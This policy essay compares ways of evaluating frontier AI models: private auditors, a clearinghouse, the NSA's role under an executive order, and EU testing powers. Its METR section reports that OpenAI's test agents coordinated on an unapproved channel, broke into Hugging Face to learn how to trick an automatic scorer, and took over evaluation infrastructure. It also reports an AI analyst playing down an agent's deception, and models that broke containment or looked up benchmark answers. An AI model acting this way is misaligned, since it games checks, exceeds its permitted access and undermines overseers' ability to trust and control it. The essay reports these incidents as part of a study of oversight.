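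The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The law directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for choosing and regulating the verification organisations, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive reported that on the same day Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California so far offers a legal model but no evidence about whether it works, because the agency must first write the requirements.

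### What outside evaluators do now

Until such systems exist, developers and evaluators settle the terms of assessments between themselves. Most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that when a developer gives an evaluator access to private files or an unreleased model, the developer has substantial influence over the assessment's timing and scope and over what the evaluator may publish.

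Private evaluators test models before release, review a developer's own account of the risks and, more recently, investigate incidents. Some charge the developer, as a consultancy would. METR has a policy of taking no payment for its independent assessments and is funded by donations, though it may accept free use of a company's models.

In July 2026, METR asked AI companies to go further by systematically logging cases of misbehaving agents and examining the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR wanted independent researchers to carry out those investigations, or at least review them. Within weeks, METR had an opportunity to do this kind of work itself.

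### METR's investigation at OpenAI

That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. It later asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account.

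METR's report opens with a summary of the main terms that beSpacific reproduced. Perrigo (2026) gives the estimate for model usage in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

| Matter | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Team | Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR |
| Time on site | Six days in total |
| Period under study | Mostly 7 to 13 July 2026 |
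| Material | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and some 70,000 messages between agents |
| Payment | No fee, but OpenAI covered model usage worth an estimated $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

METR and Redwood's investigation changed the public account of the attack. Early reports held that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, but the investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers. The reason the agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A company that only locked up the answers would therefore have left the main motive in place. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

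OpenAI gave the team unusually rich material. It had planned for two days on site but invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate. But the agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, it did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were sound. A regulator would probably want to know those things first.

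The dates were also a limit. OpenAI had disclosed that agents used unapproved message boards in training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said that on 19 July agents took over part of its evaluation infrastructure. The IT company noze pointed out in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* that this episode had not been independently investigated.

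The team also could not run the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Greenblatt estimated that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Without the main model, the team could not repeat the episode under different conditions, such as with solvable tasks, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They had to infer motives from what the agents had written at the time.

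The amount of material was also a problem. With three people on site for six days, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 messages a day, in addition to any transcripts. They handed much of the reading to AI, mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case, the AI analyst failed to spell out that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no evidence that the AI analysts had lied deliberately, but wrote that it could not rule this out.

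METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the removals METR disclosed. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* still rejected the word "independent". They argued that a company has too much control over a report's writers if it can redact the report and decide whether they come back. The published report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and in it METR describes the report's weaknesses at length, which counts against the suspicion that METR softened it. The critics' concern about future investigations is stronger, because OpenAI invited METR in and no rule obliges it to do so again.

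METR took no fee, so the usual worry that auditors depend on their clients' money hardly applies. But OpenAI chose the investigators, questions and dates, and supplied all the data.

### When the company chooses and pays its tester

The main objection to relying on private auditors is that most of them take fees from the companies they audit. A developer that dislikes a finding can hire a different evaluator the next year, and evaluators know this. Even without a bribe, an evaluator with a doubtful result can stop testing a day early, choose the milder of two wordings, or blame a failed test on faulty equipment.

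Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much harm this does, and whether a change of incentives helps, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, of which the researchers assigned about half at random to a new system:

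- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a friendly one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, so the plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again. These were the back-checks, and the auditors knew about them.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

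Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors therefore passed at least 88% of the plants that broke the limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

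This experiment is much better evidence than the comparisons between industries that usually support arguments about auditing, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It has two limits. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, and a government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller benefit. The experiment also tested auditors only on a definite measurement, where a second engineer with the same instrument should get roughly the same reading from the same chimney.

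AI evaluation offers no such reading. If a second team finds a dangerous capability in a model that the first team passed, the first team was wrong, but it may have been unlucky or less skilled rather than dishonest. If the second team also finds nothing, both may have missed something. Back-checks could still catch an evaluator that never ran the tests it described or that stopped suspiciously early, especially if the rules required evaluators to keep full transcripts. But back-checks would be a weaker deterrent than in Gujarat, because an evaluator could more easily explain away a bad result.

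### A clearinghouse for evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests some milder protections. Evaluators would disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh describe one in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (28 September 2026).

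Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them directly. Developers that opt in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, an auditor would have less reason to please any one developer. The fees would also support new auditing firms, which might otherwise find it hard to enter a market where a few developers choose their own auditors.

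They prefer this to direct testing by an independent federal agency because they expect such agencies to become less independent. They cite *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The concern is reasonable, but the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president could pressure the office that accredits auditors and assigns their work. Private auditors would reduce political influence over the results but not eliminate it.

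The proposal applies two of the Gujarat changes, neutral assignment and shared funding, but in a much smaller market. Random assignment works best with many auditors. If only three firms were qualified to examine a frontier model, a developer would still get its favourite one time in three, and a back-check would occupy one of the other two. The clearinghouse might have to spend its first years recruiting and training auditors before random assignment made much difference.

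Voluntary participation is a bigger weakness. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, whereas a developer that expected a bad result could stay outside the clearinghouse or leave it. Garcia and Siegel Singh's scheme would need to give developers a reason to join and stay. Government buyers could refuse models without an accredited audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, or insurers could charge more to cover those models. Ball's protection from lawsuits would also attract developers, but it would harm victims in the way already described.

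Even a compulsory clearinghouse would not solve the access problem METR had at OpenAI. The clearinghouse could have chosen and paid the team independently of OpenAI, but the team would still have depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, the model and permission to look beyond 13 July. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have at least accepted a duty to give access. An American clearinghouse would need a legal right to obtain data and models, and to publish its auditors' findings, before assigning auditors neutrally could work for AI as it did for factory pollution.

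## The case for a single national security assessor

Private auditors cannot see most of what intelligence agencies know about hackers, however well the state supervises them. Some people therefore want one agency whose staff hold security clearances to judge whether a model is dangerous. The United States has taken this idea furthest for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives a central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

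### Why one cleared agency

To judge whether a model makes attacks worse, a tester has to compare it with what attackers can already do. An agency that follows foreign hacking groups has a better idea of this than a company or university. It may also know of unpublished software flaws, which make good test questions because no model can have seen the answers in training.

Another reason to use a single assessor is to reduce the risk of theft. Each organisation that holds a copy of an unreleased model, or of the test questions, gives thieves one more target. If five testers each ran an independent 2% risk of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. One well-guarded site is probably still safer than five ordinary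 ones, but a break-in there could expose every developer's secrets at once. The argument is also weaker if developers keep the models on their own servers during testing.

A single agency would also be convenient for companies. A developer that deals with different officials for cyber, nuclear and chemical tests has to settle access, confidentiality and dates with each. Developers also want to know early whether the government will want to review a model they are still building, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A single agency could tell them without another agency contradicting it later.

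Having a single assessor matters more in a crisis. If a model is breaking into companies' systems, officials need to know within hours who decides how to respond, and conflicting verdicts from two agencies could leave a developer unsure whether to shut the model down. IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed the order partly because it builds institutions to detect, respond to and recover from AI security crises.

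However, convenience and speed justify only a single decision-maker, who could use results from three laboratories. Secrecy is a reason to let only a few people handle the tests, but a small group of cleared testers would meet that need.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. A model that reaches the classified threshold is a covered frontier model.

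| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | The Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cyber agency, CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Make the "determination" about covered models | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department |
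| Choose the trusted partners who get early access | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

Most readers, and probably officials too, take the second row to mean that the NSA director rules on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The wording is less clear, because the preceding sentence mentions only determining "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The director's decision might therefore concern the threshold alone, although the order names nobody else to apply it.

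NIST appears only in the first row, so its testing centre, CAISI, has no guaranteed say in which models are covered. NIST was also a late addition to that row, since its parent, the Commerce Department, joined the consultation only after the May draft, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days (the May draft allowed 90) before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Because the order places this period before the release to partners, the public may wait longer than 30 days, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release.

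The relevant section of the order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. This leaves the government's other powers, such as export controls, unchanged, so it does not rule out blocking a release. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

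### Dangers and models outside the order

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would stay below the threshold. A capability test also cannot show whether a model tends to act against its operators' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Other officials, including the nuclear specialists at the Energy Department, test for some of these dangers, but the order gives none of them a similar decision to make.

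Leaks about the finished framework suggest further gaps. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either term. National security risks could include biological ones, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments.

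Leaving out open models excludes the strongest Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a scheme built on cooperation was never going to suit Kimi K3 or Qwen. He is right that Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. The government can test an open model without anyone's permission once it is released, but by then attackers have it too. The exclusion is harder to justify for American developers of open models, who might well cooperate. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

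The leaks also suggest that various administration officials, rather than one agency, review the models that developers submit, so companies may not get the single contact that supporters of centralisation want. Outsiders can also test the same models. UK AISI published its own cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, but nobody outside the government can compare them with the classified threshold. So although others can assess how well a model can hack, only the NSA director, on the usual reading of the order, can determine whether it is covered.

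### The dispute over publishing the framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to show the framework to anyone else. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require the framework to be published. A White House official had told Axios that the administration would not necessarily broadcast a document just because it was unclassified.

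In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Developers that have read the rules can plan releases around them, which gives them an advantage over rivals that have to guess what the rules are.

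The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages but had blacked out almost everything in them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

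On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published on 2 November, reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

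The government's letter came with an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government cited on the scheme's legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages long, are messages to AI labs naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

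The government claimed that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the confidentiality of advice within government and a law about sharing cybersecurity information. For the messages about partners, it cited commercial confidentiality too, because the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

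The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified documents. Part of the framework may have been classified from the start, or officials may have classified it later, but outsiders cannot tell. The messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials had begun clearing companies for early access more than a month before they finished the rules for doing so.

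### Separating the standard from the assessment

Mingyan Liu objected for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026 that the same official sets the standard and applies it. Two kinds of error could then go unnoticed. The NSA could set the threshold too high, so that dangerous models escape review. Or it could choose a sensible threshold but misclassify a model by testing it badly, perhaps with too little time or poor elicitation. An official who does both jobs also has an incentive to overlook odd results, since admitting a problem means admitting their own mistake.

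The federally funded research centres that Liu would bring in are independent organisations with long-term ties to a sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says this arrangement allows objective analysis and quick technical work. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Liu names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University.

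Liu bases the plan on FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor checks a service before officials authorise it. The comparison is imperfect because FedRAMP's security requirements are public. A cloud company that disagrees with its assessor can look up the requirement and argue, but an AI developer could not do that with a classified benchmark.

The bigger weakness is that Liu would have the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, designate the centres. Liu counts the centres' existing work with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, and it does help with clearances and know-how, but a centre that contradicted the NSA would be correcting part of its own sponsor. A centre sponsored by the Commerce or Energy Department would have more freedom to disagree. Even so, a second group of cleared specialists with its own methods would catch some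 errors that the NSA's staff missed.

The centres' exact job would matter too. Liu describes them as assessors of the evaluation standards and as a step between developers and the deciding agencies. If they only ran the NSA's test, they could catch a badly run evaluation, but to catch a badly chosen threshold they would also need permission to question it.

### Secrecy, consultation and the right to decline

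Defenders of the order can reply that outside scrutiny would weaken the test. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, though critical of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Classification also stops developers from training a model on the questions, and stops a model from looking up the answers, as OpenAI's models did with Cybench. These are good reasons not to publish the benchmark, but they do not count against Liu's proposal, because the research centres would have clearances and secure buildings.

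Consultation is another safeguard. The NSA director has to consult officials who know the subject, including the head of CISA, and three departments build the benchmark together. Liu's description of one official acting without any check is therefore somewhat exaggerated. But the director does not need anyone's agreement, and the order does not require officials to record disagreements. The officials consulted also all work for the same administration, so their second opinions are not independent. Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give oversight to a civilian agency, told Nolan that the work belonged where people could see and question it. Giving it to a civilian agency would not guarantee that, since CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November.

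The defence that matters most to companies is that they can decline to take part. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute in reply: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman has a point about models already on the market, but the NSA would struggle to run its benchmark on an unreleased model that the developer refused to share.

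Events in June suggest that refusal could hurt a company. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The White House was also publicly pressing Meta to submit its models, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may also find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

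The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement de facto licensing. Neither has shown that the government punished a company for declining the framework, which did not exist until the end of July. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls under a different power, and the Center accepts that they may have been legitimate. Still, any developer that watched what happened to Anthropic would hesitate before refusing, so the right to decline is a weak substitute for a way to contest a wrong decision.

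### How much of a test has to stay secret

The parts of a test differ a good deal in how secret they are, but supporters and critics of the order often argue as if the whole test were either secret or public.

| Part of the test | Secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and solutions | Yes | Developers could train on them, and they may reveal unpublished software flaws |
| Exact threshold | Probably | A developer could tune a model to score just below it |
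| General description of the threshold | No | Companies need to know roughly what counts as dangerous |
| Detailed results | Yes, at least until repairs are made | They could show an attacker how to use the model |
| Overall result | Usually not | It reveals little about method and lets others prepare |
| Names of trusted partners | Perhaps | Thieves would know whom to target |
| Criteria for choosing partners | No | Applicants need to know how to qualify |
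| Procedure, error rates and rules of appeal | No | They reveal no questions and no flaws |

UK AISI published the general design of Zero Energy and the results, so a government can publish more than the American one does. The NSA may hold information that the British evaluators did not use, so its benchmark could need tighter protection. That would justify withholding more detail, but not concealing that a result exists or the name of the official responsible for it.

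Much of the American framework probably belongs in the last row of the table. The order required the framework to cover how developers approach the government, how officials protect the models and how the two sides choose partners. Some of that could help a thief, such as where officials store a model, and the government could redact those passages. Instead, the government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate out anything it could release. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function, which would leave the customer lists confidential.

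Error rates need not be too sensitive to publish. Suppose a benchmark had 50 independent tasks, slightly more than the 41 behind Kimi K3's cyber score, and a model was covered if it solved at least 30. A model that solves 55% of such tasks on average would still reach 30 more than a quarter of the time, while one that solves 65% would fall short nearly one time in five. The agency could publish how often it expects to misjudge models five percentage points above or below the threshold without revealing the threshold itself. It could also have two teams test the same models separately and report how often they disagree. This would catch mistakes in elicitation that the calculation misses.

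Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge the test, as Aya Ibrahim complains in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Developers might learn how their own models scored, but under the order officials share assessments only "as appropriate". A developer given a score without an error rate could not tell whether the result was close enough to be worth contesting.

An appeal could give that developer a hearing while keeping the test confidential. The rules would be public, but a panel with security clearances would examine the transcripts in private and order a second test if the first looked doubtful. The developer might need its own cleared staff to take part, which would be easier for Google than for a start-up.

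However, appeals would correct only mistaken findings that a model is dangerous, because a developer has no reason to contest a finding that its model is safe. A mistaken finding of safety could let a dangerous model be released without review, so someone else would have to look for those mistakes. A research centre could do this by retesting a random sample of the models that the NSA had placed below the threshold, with the authority to report to Congress in secret when it disagreed.

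## The case for keeping regulator testing in reserve

A regulator can influence how well others test without testing every model itself. It can leave routine testing to developers and outside evaluators, read their reports, and step in only when the evidence is insufficient. The European Union has written this arrangement into law.

The main advantage of keeping regulator testing in reserve is that it saves the regulator's resources. Developers test their own models anyway, and a regulator that repeated every test would spend most of its time confirming results that nobody doubted. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it has to choose its cases. The power to test can also influence developers that the regulator never tests, because a company that might have to hand over its model has a reason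 to test it properly first. American regulators of company accounts and power-grid cybersecurity already work this way.

The Decoder reported that an early draft of the EU's Code of Practice named the EU regulator, the AI Office, as a possible tester of models before release. The final Code, published in July 2025, relies on independent external evaluators instead.

### When the Commission may test a model

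The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two purposes. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, without first requesting documents. In both cases it has to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

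The AI Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Office may then investigate the model for systemic risk. The panel has 60 members, according to CAIS (2026), a research organisation that employs one of them. The Act names these alerts as a particular reason to investigate but not the only one, so the AI Office can also act on its own suspicion.

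The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, with detailed rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. It can advertise for experts and keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission would lose some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Developers can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

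Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs (the interfaces other software uses to reach it) or other technical means, including source code. Under the implementing rules, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can demand all the access the developer's own employees have, which would permit white-box testing. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

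A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Usually the two sides talk first, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In urgent cases, the implementing rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a prima facie breach of the Act.

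The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the implementing rules took effect on 10 August. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It did not change Article 92, according to the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, which marks the Omnibus's changes.

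### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

The Act lets the Commission check the evidence, while the Code of Practice sets out how developers should produce it. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it meets its obligations.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions:

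- The model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the Code. The developer has to support this with evidence such as comparable benchmark results.
- The developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It has to have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days.

A developer that cannot find an outside evaluator still has to test the model itself. It also has to explain to the AI Office why no outside evaluator took part, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the lack of an outside evaluator does not block the release or shift the testing to the AI Office.

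Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified, which the AI Office is still deciding. In July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need testing skills and expertise in the risk, and the developer could have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. In its report, published in October, the AI Office describes its views as open to change.

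A strict standard would keep out weak evaluators, but if few organisations met it, more developers could truthfully report that they had found no qualified evaluator. The AI Office would then get fewer outside evaluations unless it also helped new evaluators to qualify.

### How the fallbacks work for one developer

Suppose Tern, an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, has signed the Code and is about to release a new model.

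1. Tern compares the model with its previous one. The new model scores much higher on biology benchmarks, so Tern cannot call it similarly safe and needs an outside evaluator.
2. Tern advertises for 20 business days. One applicant has no free staff until after the planned release, another knows little biology, and nobody else applies.
3. Tern tests the model itself, judges the risk acceptable and releases it. Its report to the AI Office describes the tests and the failed search.
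4. The AI Office notices that Tern's biology testers had only three days and never used a version without safeguards. It requests the full transcripts under Article 91.
5. The transcripts don't settle the matter, so the AI Office consults the Board and opens an evaluation under Article 92. If it had suspected a systemic risk from the start, or received an alert from the scientific panel, it could have skipped the request for transcripts.
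6. The Commission decides who will test the model. It can use its own staff, a contractor or a member of the scientific panel, after checking that any outsider is independent of Tern.
7. The Commission issues a decision that lists the access it needs and sets a deadline. If Tern refuses, the fine can reach €60 million.
8. The tests show that the model gives dangerous help. The Commission can accept a binding promise of better safeguards, order them, or restrict or withdraw the model.

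A fallback evaluator tests a model when the body originally expected to test it cannot or does not. In this example, the first fallback is Tern itself, the least independent tester available. The public tester comes last, after customers have been using the model for weeks.

The Commission could act sooner, because it can evaluate models before release, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But it would have to learn about the problem before release, and in this example only Tern and the evaluators who applied know that the search failed. If developers had to tell the AI Office as soon as a search failed, the Office would have time to find a tester. Developers would have to begin well ahead of a launch, since 20 business days of searching followed by the 20 that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations already come to eight weeks.

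### How far the AI Office has gone

The AI Office began with requests for information. It sent the first formal ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reported that they went to more than 30 developers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office.

By late November the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. It asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the incident affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

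The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office therefore appears to have used its power to ask questions but not yet its power to test. Good answers might make an evaluation unnecessary, so this doesn't show that the reserve power has failed. But nobody has yet seen how long an Article 92 evaluation takes, or whether a major developer would hand over its weights without going to court.

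### The contractors

The AI Office has prepared for testing by hiring outside specialists. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (May 2025) reported a €9 million tender divided into six contracts. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth pays for software and computing support to test AI agents. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice calls for risk models, new tests that only the Commission may use, regular briefings, and, on demand, red-teaming (attacks on the model by testers) or uplift studies.

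Several contractors have since announced their roles. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and mentions a subcontract on manipulation. Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the cyber team. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR, among others, to help spot signs of models escaping human oversight.

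| Risk | Contractors | Announcement or term |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors | Three years, announced February 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory | Reported November 2026 |
| Loss of control | METR and others | Reported March 2026 |
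| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor | Announced February 2026 |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics | To the end of 2028 |

The budget is small for this much work. If the AI Office split €9 million evenly across six contracts and three years, each contract would get €500,000 a year. METR's short investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of AI computing alone. A contractor could not afford many investigations like that unless the Commission found more money or made the developer pay.

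### Two American laws that rely on disclosure

California and New York also leave testing to developers, but neither state has a comparable power to run its own tests. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a model, including how far they used third-party evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

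Under both laws, the state can sue a developer that breaks the rules or makes false statements. Neither law gives officials a general right to demand a model and test it. If Tern operated only in California, it would have to disclose how much outsiders had taken part in its testing, and the state could punish it for lying. But an honest report of weak tests would not lead to better ones unless customers, journalists or insurers pressured Tern.

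Disclosure requires little of the government and gives outsiders claims to check, but they may lack the access to check them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and third-party evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of both state laws and the EU's rules. Apollo sells and conducts evaluations, so it would benefit from wider access, but the problem is real because a published summary can't show how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

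### Would the regulator know when to step in?

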